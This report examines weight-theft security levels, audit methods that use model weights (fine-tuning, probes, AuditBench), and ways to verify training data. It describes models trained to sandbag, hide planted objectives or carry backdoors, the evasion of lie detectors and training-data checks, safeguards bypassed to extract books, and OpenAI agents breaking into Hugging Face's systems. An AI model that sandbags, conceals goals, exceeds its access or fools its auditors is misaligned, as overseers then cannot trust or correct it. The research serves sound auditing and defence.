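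### RAND's five security levels

Thieves who take a model's weights avoid most of the cost of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to identify 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribery, malicious software and armed break-ins. It also defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

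| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Access controls, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
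| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. The biggest change for a company's own staff comes at SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. A developer could meet every requirement of SL2 and still be unable to stop a disgruntled engineer from stealing the model.

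The SL4 limit on how fast data can leave works because the weights are large. If the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes, and the security team might notice in that time. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and disruptive.

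The experts agreed on most requirements for the lower security levels but much less on those for the higher ones. Some believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and others considered such a small number unnecessary or impractical.

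RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The first attempt at a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. The standard gives developers a target, but it doesn't show that any of them has reached SL5.

### What a security statement leaves unproved

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies have not publicly stated which of RAND's levels they meet, and that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. SL2, a fairly basic level, requires developers to keep weights only on servers, so any company that allows this would not meet it, however good its data centres are.

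Even when the security statements that large developers publish under California's SB 53 are vague, a reviewer can compare the listed measures with RAND's and look for gaps. If a developer describes its firewalls and encryption at length but doesn't mention insider threats, the reviewer should assume that the developer falls short of SL3 until it shows otherwise.

The reviewer still has to take much of the statement on trust. It might list a measure that the company has only partly installed or that staff routinely bypass. It might also leave out backups, test versions and copies held by cloud companies. RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure copy even if the main one is well protected, and any copy given to a reviewer would need the same protection. Heron's developer could honestly believe that it meets SL3 while thirty-five undeclared employees can copy the weights. RAND did not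 design its benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so two companies could both claim SL3 and mean different things by it.

A company's statement that nobody has stolen its weights is even weaker evidence. RAND counts only one or two known leaks of leading models, Meta's in 2023 and arguably one of Mistral's in 2024. But many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. The most capable attackers often stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them.

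Officials asked companies for more detail several times in 2026. In April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked AI companies how they vet and monitor staff with privileged access. Their letter compares stealing weights to stealing "a finished AI product" instead of a blueprint (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators also asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many of them have direct or indirect access to weights. The number of Chinese nationals with access would reveal little about security, because it omits everyone else who could copy the weights and be bribed or blackmailed. The total number of people with access, and what each of them can do, would be more useful.

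The European Commission's requests followed in August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler gives that date and Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 26 August about the first use of the new powers that week. According to Mondaq, the security questions cover physical, human and AI-related risks, which could include a break-in at a data centre, a bribed employee and a model that attacks its developer's own systems. The threat of a fine should make the replies more reliable than a voluntary statement, but they could still contain mistakes that the company hasn't noticed.

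Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September to ask about their defences and every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their weights. Alper notes in a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights are known, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation. The companies' answers could easily mislead, because a company that is good at detecting intruders will list more attempts than one that misses them. A short list might therefore reflect poor detection.

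Even an accurate and complete statement about the weights would not cover everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods and design knowledge that make models better. Developers can lock weights in one place, but this knowledge is spread across source code, messages and people's memories. An employee could reveal some of it in a short conversation. A rival with this knowledge and enough data and computing power might build a similar model without obtaining the original weights.

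## What testing with access to the weights reveals

A model's weights are numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in several of the experiments below, has about 70 billion of them. No single number stands for virology or dishonesty, so a reviewer has to run the model, train it further, or measure its internal activity while it runs, rather than just read the files. In this section, "weight access" means a reviewer's permission to do these things, regardless of who else can obtain the weights.

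The table shows the least access that each test requires.

| Test | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Asking questions with the safeguards off | Black-box access to a helpful-only version |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, or having it continue raw text | Grey-box control over the input format |
| Fine-tuning on the reviewer's own examples | A fine-tuning service, or hosted access |
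| Running a lie detector on internal activity | Grey-box access to the activations of at least one layer |
| Searching for faults with gradients, or altering activations | Hosted white-box access |
| Running tests that the developer cannot observe | A copy of the weights |

### Testing without safeguards

The simplest test is to ask a model dangerous questions after removing whatever stops it from answering. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025, one set of questions covered the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and a reviewer who tested only that version would have recorded the same score. OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts was 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version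 trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat the experts.

The result of such a test depends on how well the developer made the helpful-only version. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training which removes only open refusals may leave a model quietly doing worse than it could.

### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning can show how close a model is to an ability it does not display. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tried to recover it with 11 methods, five of which used only prompts and six of which changed the model's activations or weights.

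The original model answered 70% of the questions in WMDP-Bio correctly. The unlearning method with the best overall score reduced this to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The most successful prompts raised it to only 28%, although the researchers had used gradients to design some of them. The most successful change to the model itself raised it to 66%. A reviewer who could only write prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though changing the model could restore nearly all of it.

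Fine-tuning reversed the effects of the leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps. The speed at which an ability returns may therefore help a reviewer tell whether a developer kept the knowledge out of a model or only suppressed it. The comparison is rough, because the two results come from separate teams that used different models and training data.

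These tests are also useful for closed models, because a reviewer cannot try every prompt users might write. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning brought back more knowledge than the best prompts did, so a reviewer could use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve. Fine-tuning also took less computation than the leading prompt-search methods.

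### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, a strong system for reinforcement learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model for biology and for hacking, using the same software that OpenAI used to train its own reasoning models.

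In biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and fine-tuned it on specialist datasets. They compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", its safety framework's rating for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

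Training on 264 hacking challenges raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulations of whole computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which more hacking practice would not necessarily fix.

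OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The researchers also found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They did not fine-tune the other models, so the real difference was probably even smaller.

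The tests may have underestimated the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. The result applies to one model from 2025, and the researchers warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

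The same work provides a rare check on a claim about training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but did not do so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. The reduction had no substantial effect on what the model could do, though a regulator who read about it in a disclosure might have counted it as a safeguard.

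An outside reviewer with a copy of the weights could not easily repeat OpenAI's work, which relied on the company's internal training software and private datasets. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning. A reviewer with hosted access and the developer's training tools might therefore get closer to finding a model's limits than one who has the weights but must build everything else.

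### How a detector reads internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These activations are easier to study than the weights because each list belongs to a particular input. The simplest detector, a linear probe, takes the list h for one reply and computes a score:

s = w · h + b

Researchers start with replies known to be honest or dishonest, and adjust w and b until the dishonest replies get higher scores. They usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen dishonest reply above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

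A detector needs labelled training examples, but a reviewer seldom has any in which the model was really trying to deceive. Researchers usually tell a model to lie, train the detector on the results, and hope it recognises other lies.

### What internal access adds, and for which questions

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access helps an audit compared with more test data or a larger detector. They varied all three in steps, trained detectors at every combination, and recorded how well each detector worked. The results differed for each of the three kinds of audit they studied.

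In one fairness audit, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to make yes-or-no predictions and had the auditor estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error of these estimates by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's detector was fairly large. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting more of them.

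Another audit looked for manipulated responses, in which a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the classifier's real response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flips but still looks plausible. An auditor who saw only the predictions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however much data or computing they had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains traces of the real input that later layers lose. With all of this access, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69.

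The classifiers in these two audits took only five numbers as input and were very different from a frontier model. It is uncertain whether a detector could catch the developer of a large language model doing the same thing. But the manipulation result shows that an auditor who sees only outputs can be unable to detect manipulation by a developer who chooses which outputs to send.

The audit for lies used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. From a public collection, the researchers took conversations in which the models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise judged correctly. They gave the detector the question and the reply but not the instructions.

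With 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92 on only 100 conversations and 0.98 on 3,000. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, since each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. This result supports a modest form of grey-box access, because a developer could supply one layer of activations through a remote interface without handing over the weights.

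The averages don't show how results differed between models. Detectors using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Contrary to the general pattern, deeper layers kept helping on Mistral, and additional conversations could make up for missing layers. A rule that set the amount of access based on tests with Gemma would give a reviewer of Mistral too little.

The detectors were much worse at recognising unfamiliar lies. With the most data and the deepest access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model denied knowing something after a user stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, and the detectors for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Training the detectors on more conversations usually made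 them slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lies.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, rather than lying in general. If so, a score of 0.99 in a reviewer's report would be weak evidence about whether Heron deceives its users for reasons of its own. The reviewer should ask what kinds of lie the detector was trained on and how well it detected other kinds.

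### Searching for a planted objective

A detector looks for something specific, but a reviewer may not know what is wrong with a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a planted objective. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective.

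The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. However, no team had only the weights or only the data, so the experiment could not separate their effects. It is good evidence that the two together help, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which one to request.

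Experiments with people are hard to repeat because anyone who knows the answer can't be used for a second attempt. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

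| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that chooses the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helpers, which Sheshadri and colleagues call black-box tools, worked without access to the model's internal activity. They still require more control over the input than a chat window gives, so a reviewer with access only to the ordinary product could not use them.

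Tools that read or altered activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on another group and lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on the rest. The attempt to make models more honest did particularly badly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

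In some cases, an internal tool made a large difference. One model was biased against laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. When it used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, the features pointed to topics such as AI governance, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. Two of the helpers did better, with 15 of 16.

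A useful clue did not always lead to the right conclusion. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions, but the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Stronger agents or skilled people may use such clues better. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than faults that develop gradually over a whole training run, because short, narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations.

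### Detecting deliberate underperformance

If a model deliberately did badly on a test of hacking or virology, which researchers call sandbagging, a reviewer might approve it because of its low score. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, organised a contest to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging.

One team trained two of five models to underperform unless the input contained a hidden signal, and left the abilities of the other three almost intact. It also gave several models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people received the weights of all five and had to identify which were underperforming, and on which tests.

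The evaluators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, writing prompts and using probes for deception, but were not allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed Cedar, one of the two harmful ones, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They relied mainly on the transcripts, in which harmless habits looked suspicious and Cedar's wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team did not trust them, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits.

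In a further 80 person-hours, the evaluators could also fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example caused a large jump in its scores, which led them to identify it as underperforming. Overall, they classified two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average. They ran out of time before trying the method on every model and test, but later analysis suggested that it would probably have exposed the other underperforming model.

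Fine-tuning on one correct example restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the harmless models, so a jump in scores does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. This matters less to a reviewer assessing how dangerous a model is, because the score after training is the better estimate whatever caused the lower score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the method for removing possible underperformance in the short term, and consider detection a harder problem.

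The example had to come from the test itself. Training the models on other tasks, or training them not to refuse, did not reliably work. A reviewer who suspects that Heron is hiding its knowledge of virology would therefore need an expert to write at least one correct answer to a question from the virology test, and permission to train the model on it.

The study included only ten models, across a practice round and the contest, and one team of evaluators, which is too few to estimate how often reviewers would succeed in general. The researchers also directly trained the models to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that came to underperform without such training could be easier to catch, particularly if it wrote out its reasoning, or harder if it adapted to the reviewer's methods. Getting it to perform at its full ability might also take more than one example.

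### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024, before any of these experiments, that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A black-box reviewer has to guess which inputs matter and will probably miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. The model's own explanations don't help much, because they often don't match how it reached its answers. Casper and colleagues also quote Google's 2021 statement to the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

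The evidence on fine-tuning strongly supports Casper and colleagues. Prompts alone missed most of the biology knowledge that Che and colleagues recovered with fine-tuning, and Taylor and colleagues' evaluators could not identify Cedar until they were allowed to train it. But reviewers can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights or activations. A developer could offer fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI has done for GPT-3.5, but it would have to let reviewers use training examples it would normally prohibit.

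The case for reading a model's internal activity is weaker. This method helped with familiar lies and manipulated responses, but the best tools in AuditBench worked through prompts. Casper and colleagues hoped that internal evidence could also show that a fault was absent. In their example, a reviewer wants to know whether a model flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. None of the experiments here produced such evidence about a language model, and a classifier's failure could always mean that the classifier was poor.

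*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the opposing case that black-box tests show how the system will behave in practice, and that reviewers can repeat them easily on almost any kind of model. Testing the system customers will use is an advantage over testing an altered model. However, black-box tests depend on the developer sending back the model's real responses, and Goyal and colleagues' manipulation test shows that an auditor who sees only the final predictions may be unable to tell whether they are real.

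Black-box access is therefore enough for some questions, such as whether a system's decisions favour one group, provided that the reviewer can send many queries and has reason to trust the replies. It is a poor basis for concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For that, the evidence suggests that reviewers should request fine-tuning access first, then control over the input format and the activations of one layer. Charnock and colleagues would reserve full white-box access for cases such as a sudden large advance in capability or a release decision that depends on the results. That seems reasonable because tools for examining a model's internals have added little so far, although better tools could strengthen the case for full access.

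### What these tests cannot establish

No search can prove that a model has no hidden fault, and the value of a clean result depends on how good the search was. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has planted a fault in Heron. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded an average of 22% of the time on the hardest group of models. If a search that good finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 8%. On the easiest group, the best tool succeeded 87% of the time, and a clean result from a search that good would lower the chance to about 1.5%. The reviewer cannot know which group Heron resembles.

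The results also depend heavily on skill, time and computing power. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, so a government team that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning might report a much lower maximum capability for the same model. Taylor and colleagues' evaluators ran out of time even though they had prepared their methods in advance. A report that a reviewer "had access to the weights" is hard to interpret unless it also states how many people worked on the model, for how long, and what they tried.

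Reviewers may also be unable to test the model they are investigating. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

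Tests on the weights leave out any tools the reviewer did not connect, as well as the filters and monitoring. A model that failed at hacking with basic tools might succeed with better software around it and the same weights. The weights may also change. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and says the scores are not exactly comparable with those of the released version. Those two versions had similar abilities, but if Heron's developer trains the model further a month after the review, the results will describe a model that customers no longer use.

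## Checking that the disclosed data and weights are the real ones

A reviewer can inspect data and test weights thoroughly and still be misled, because the developer may have handed over the wrong files. Suppose Heron's developer deletes the Portuguese virology papers from the copy of the data that it shows the reviewer. The reviewer searches the copy, finds no hazardous virology, and writes an accurate report about a dataset that nobody used. A reviewer who wants to rule this out has three claims to check:

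- The developer trained the model on the data it listed.
- The developer trained the model on nothing else.
- The weights the reviewer examined are the ones customers use.

A developer might claim credit for safety training it skipped by listing data it never used. The reviewer can test this claim because the listed texts are available, and a model trained on them should show some trace of them. Checking that the reviewed weights match the deployed ones is simple in principle, since it means comparing two files.

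It is hardest to show that the developer used nothing else, because the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. The undeclared material could be a website, the output of another model, or an earlier model's weights that the developer started from instead of random numbers. It could be as small as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than new text. The tester runs the text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted it:

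loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log p(token t, given the tokens before it), over all T tokens

A low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text, but a standard legal clause would also get a low loss because it is easy to predict. Stronger methods correct for this. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it. The tester then fits a bell curve to each group's losses on the text and calculates which curve better explains the loss of the model under investigation.

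Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the attacks barely beat random guessing. The researchers give two reasons. Developers train these models with only a few passes over huge datasets, so any one document has little effect on the model. Texts outside the dataset can also closely resemble texts inside it. For example, a news story that was left out may share most of its sentences with one that was included.

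Other researchers had reported an AUROC of about 0.8, but many had compared texts from before the model's training cutoff with texts written later. An attack can score well on that comparison by detecting new names and topics rather than membership in the training data.

The attacks may have failed only because researchers lacked the compute to train the reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUROC did not exceed about 0.7 when models were trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. It was 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.55 for the largest. Repeating data made detection easier. For a model with 44 million parameters,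 the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

A regulator could not easily run LiRA on a frontier model. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that LiRA typically needs dozens of reference models trained under matching conditions, and that training them is prohibitively expensive for large models.

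Membership inference works better on collections of documents than on single documents, because small differences add up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can succeed on language models by combining evidence from many documents. A test with an AUROC of only 0.55 on single documents could reach 0.99 on batches of 400. This assumes that the documents are independent, that their scores follow bell curves, and that each batch was either entirely in the training data or entirely absent. A reviewer could therefore learn more by testing a supplier's whole archive than by testing one document.

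### Why a positive result may not be proof

Suppose a reviewer tests whether each of 10,000 virology papers was in Heron's training data, and 100 of them were. The reviewer has a good test, which flags half of the papers that were in the data and only 1% of those that were not. It flags 50 papers correctly and 99 wrongly (1% of 9,900), so only about a third of the flagged papers were in the data. If 5,000 of the papers had been in the data, the same test would have flagged 2,500 correctly and 50 wrongly, and 98% of the flags would have been right.

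Real tests of language models are weaker. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.7 and the same 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag only about 6 of the 100 papers, alongside 99 false flags.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found the same problem in experiments. The share of correct flags fell from nearly perfect to much lower when the researchers assumed that few of the tested records were in the training data and used models trained to avoid memorising it. The scores still ranked records usefully, so a reviewer could use them to choose which documents to ask the developer about.

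The false-positive rate is uncertain. To measure it, the reviewer needs texts that resemble the suspect ones but were definitely not in the training data, and nobody outside the company can be sure of having any. The developer could provide such texts by setting aside a random part of its data for the reviewer before training.

### What a model can reproduce

If a model writes out a long passage word for word, that is much stronger evidence that it was trained on the passage, because it could hardly do so by chance. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models for memorisation of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, and it could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's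 Stone* from the first few words.

Commercial models have safeguards against this, but they do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025, and counted only long passages that were nearly word for word. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini or Grok. They used different settings for each model, so the percentages do not show which model had memorised the most.

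In one study, most experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, although Llama was known to have memorised most of the books. A failed attempt to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that it was absent from the training data. The evidence is even weaker for an obscure virology paper, which may appear in the data only once, than for a best-seller, which may appear many times.

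Extracting a text from the model can expose a false denial, but it does not show where the developer got the text. The text of a book might have come from a licensed copy, a pirated copy or long quotations on fan websites, and the source matters for copyright. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it, so a reviewer may learn something from one method when the other fails.

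Researchers have also tried to infer the training data from the weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They searched a large public collection of text for documents whose gradients would move the weights in the same direction as the fine-tuning had. They then trained a model on the selected documents to see how well these could replace the real data. When sorting news articles, this model scored 80%, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark.

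This method finds useful substitutes for the training data, but it does not identify the data the developer used. If it selected virology papers for Heron, the reviewer would have good reason to ask about virology in post-training, but could not conclude that the developer had used those particular papers. The reviewer would also need both sets of weights, which developers of closed models normally do not release.

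### Proof-of-training-data, step by step

All of these methods look for traces of the data in a finished model. A cooperative developer can instead keep records that make a false account of the training hard to fabricate. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this proof-of-training-data.

It depends on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes like the fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike those fingerprints, a hash changes completely if even one character of the file does. The procedure works as follows:

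1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will train on the documents.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the reviewer a transcript, which consists of the data, the training code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
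4. The reviewer recomputes the seed from the data and confirms that it gives the declared starting weights and order.
5. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the reviewer takes a small sample of the data and tests whether the model had just trained on it. The reviewer also checks how far the weights moved.
6. The reviewer re-runs the training for any segment that looks suspicious, and for some chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint.

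The seed prevents a dishonest developer from choosing starting weights very close to the finished model and inventing a short, harmless history to connect them. If the developer changes one document, the seed produces entirely different starting weights and a different data order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints.

The test in step 5 uses a short-lived form of memorisation. Choi and colleagues measure it for each document as the average loss on text held out of training minus the loss on that document. This difference is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, and then fades. If the developer made up a checkpoint, or skipped much of the data it claimed to use, the peak is missing or too low.

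The researchers tried the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and tried some of its tests on models with up to 1 billion. The tests exposed a transcript that joined two separate training runs and another that contained invented checkpoints. They could also detect when the developer had not trained on some of the listed data.

Undeclared data was harder to detect. The memorisation test could not reveal it because the reviewer can only test disclosed documents. When the researchers added a large amount of extra data to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed that something was wrong. But a developer could hide this movement by also leaving some of the declared data out of training.

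### What the procedure costs and what it misses

The tests in steps 4 and 5 use about 1% of the data and add 1.3% to the cost of training. Re-running segments costs more. If a developer spent $100 million on computing, re-running 5% of the training would cost about $5 million.

The reviewer needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the original training, along with the data, the code and every checkpoint, which is very broad access to the model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes of these files and make the files themselves available on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust, but they leave the details to later work.

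The procedure cannot detect small amounts of undeclared data, so the researchers say it cannot yet catch copyright violations or planted backdoors. Suppose Heron's training had 1,000 segments, and all 250 planted web pages were in one of them. A reviewer who re-ran 50 segments at random would have a 5% chance of including that one. Even then, the re-run might look normal, because the pages could change the weights by less than the differences a reviewer has to accept. Some difference is unavoidable because different computers round numbers differently, so a re-run never gives exactly the same weights.

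The procedure also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the seed has to come from data that exists before training starts, and the model produces its own attempts during training. So a regulator could not use it to verify what Heron learned from the security contractor's practice tasks.

### Later work on larger models

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, and replays about 1% of the updates while training continues. They report that it reliably detects added data, which Choi and colleagues' statistical test does not.

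The chance of catching the extra data depends on how it is spread across updates. If the 250 pages affected 250 different updates, and each update had a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one would be about 92%. If they affected only 10 updates, it would be about 10%. Liu and Sharma spread the added data evenly in their tests, which a careful attacker would avoid. Their system also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines. They assume the developer cannot forge or alter this program, but a company with strong engineers and a reason to cheat might be able to.

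Another approach removes the rounding differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Gensyn whose training anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time, even on a different type of computer. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Gensyn's software uses the same order on every computer, so an honest re-run of a step matches the published weights exactly. If the original step had included even one undeclared document, the weights would not match.

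If people re-ran every step and all the results matched, this would establish that the developer used nothing else. There are 80,957 steps, so Gensyn proposes that many volunteers each check a few. The data and checkpoints are public, which suits an open project but would be unacceptable to most frontier model developers. The paper is also Gensyn's own account of its product.

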